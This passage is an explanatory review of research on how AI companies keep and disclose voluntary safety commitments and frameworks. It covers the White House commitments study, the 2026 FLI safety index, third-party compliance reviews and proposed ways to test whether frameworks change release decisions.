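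Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research became less specific in version 3.0 of its framework, although the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its definitions. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration, while version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates.

Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and settled the disputed cases himself under rules he wrote. No other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with him about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% is less certain than the direction of the pattern. He does not claim that companies hid anything, since people who write change logs may just be more eager to describe what they added.

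### What companies disclosed about their White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to score what companies did, whereas the other studies of promises look mainly at documents. Sixteen companies had agreed to eight commitments, which the White House first secured in July 2023, on matters such as testing, security and research on social harms. The paper divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats.

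A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first signatories, scored lowest at 13%.

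Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven got zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average score in this area as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The company scores it describes are consistent with 17%.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they were doing. A company may have excellent protection against theft but not describe it, because a description could help a thief. Some signatories mostly used other companies' models, so they had few weights of their own to protect. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three security questions, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

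High scores can also be misleading. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that made no models for generating them passed automatically. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All sixteen companies passed the question on reporting what their models can do, but they already had strong commercial reasons to advertise this.

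For these reasons, the 53% is best read as a measure of how much evidence companies had published. The study also has no baseline from before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. However, the first group included most of the leading developers, whose ordinary practices may already have been closer to the commitments.

### Grades for 2026

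The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's summer index, published in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June. The indicators include safety frameworks, as well as privacy and military use, which most frameworks leave out.

Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Its score was 2.66 out of 4.3, almost the same as its 2.67 in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind's from 2.08 to 2.01. No company received a grade above D+ for preparing for existential risks.

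Between the two editions, Anthropic removed its general duty to pause, which was its best-known promise. Its grade for safety frameworks still rose from C+ to B−, so readers could not have learned of the removal from the grades alone. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers may have given Anthropic credit for additions such as external review of its Risk Reports. The grade may also have risen because reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked and the panel had gained a member.

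Axios cautioned in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights and let customers choose the safety controls. The institute says it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume their reports are true.

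### Who checks whether a company complied

An outsider with access to internal records could do better. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. A company that has promised very little can pass a compliance review and still fail an adequacy review.

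In the most modest review the paper describes, an accounting firm would read documents such as policies and organisation charts, and the company would announce only that a review had taken place. In the most thorough, specialists would also interview staff and inspect technical systems, and the company would publish a summary and delay certain releases until it complied in the most important areas. The paper acknowledges that reviewers could leak secrets and that employees might be less candid in front of them.

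Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews by 2025, but no outside reviewer's full report on compliance with a framework appears to be public. METR's published reviews of Anthropic mostly assess whether its conclusions about risk are sound. The fullest public list of failures to comply is still the four shortfalls Anthropic reported in its own compliance in 2024.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that more disclosure would not solve this problem. He rated six ways of governing AI or similar dangers against six requirements drawn from political theory. The companies' voluntary commitments, including their frameworks, failed on four: legitimacy, accountability, resilience, and the ability of affected people to contest decisions. His main complaint is that the companies alone decide what counts as safe, test whether they have achieved it, and interpret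 the results.

He contrasts this with the American regulation of medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer must give the regulator evidence before it sells a device, and the regulator can recall the device later. The regulator can also approve a range of later changes in advance, and changes outside that range may need a new review. An AI company, however, can rewrite its framework without any regulator's approval.

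Rost did all the ratings himself, using requirements he had assembled in an earlier paper. He acknowledges that the voluntary commitments combine the weakest institutions in his sample with some of the most capable AI, so he cannot tell which of the two causes the failures. His claim that no body can impose consequences is too strong, because California's SB 53 now penalises large developers that break their own frameworks. However, the companies still write the thresholds in those frameworks.

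### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies measures whether a framework changed a decision that AI principles would have left unchanged. McNamara and his colleagues compared two groups of people facing the same choices, but they tested a professional code on hypothetical cases. The studies of frameworks and commitments cover real companies but have no comparison group.

Comparing early and late adopters of frameworks would provide little evidence of whether the frameworks change what companies do, because there are only about a dozen adopters and the early ones were probably already more worried about catastrophic risk. Companies could provide better evidence by recording, before each dangerous-capability test, what they would do with the model if they had no framework, and letting an outside evaluator compare that with what they did. Staff might still slant their answers if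 they knew someone would check.

An experiment would be easier to arrange. Researchers could give experienced safety staff the same test results for an imaginary model, and ask some to decide whether to release it under a set of principles and others under a framework with thresholds. Like the 2018 study, this would have the weakness that the decisions have no consequences for the company. Real decisions do, but they come one at a time and have several possible causes. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra after applying a written threshold, but it had also just suffered the Hugging Face break-in, and a company with only principles might have slowed down too.
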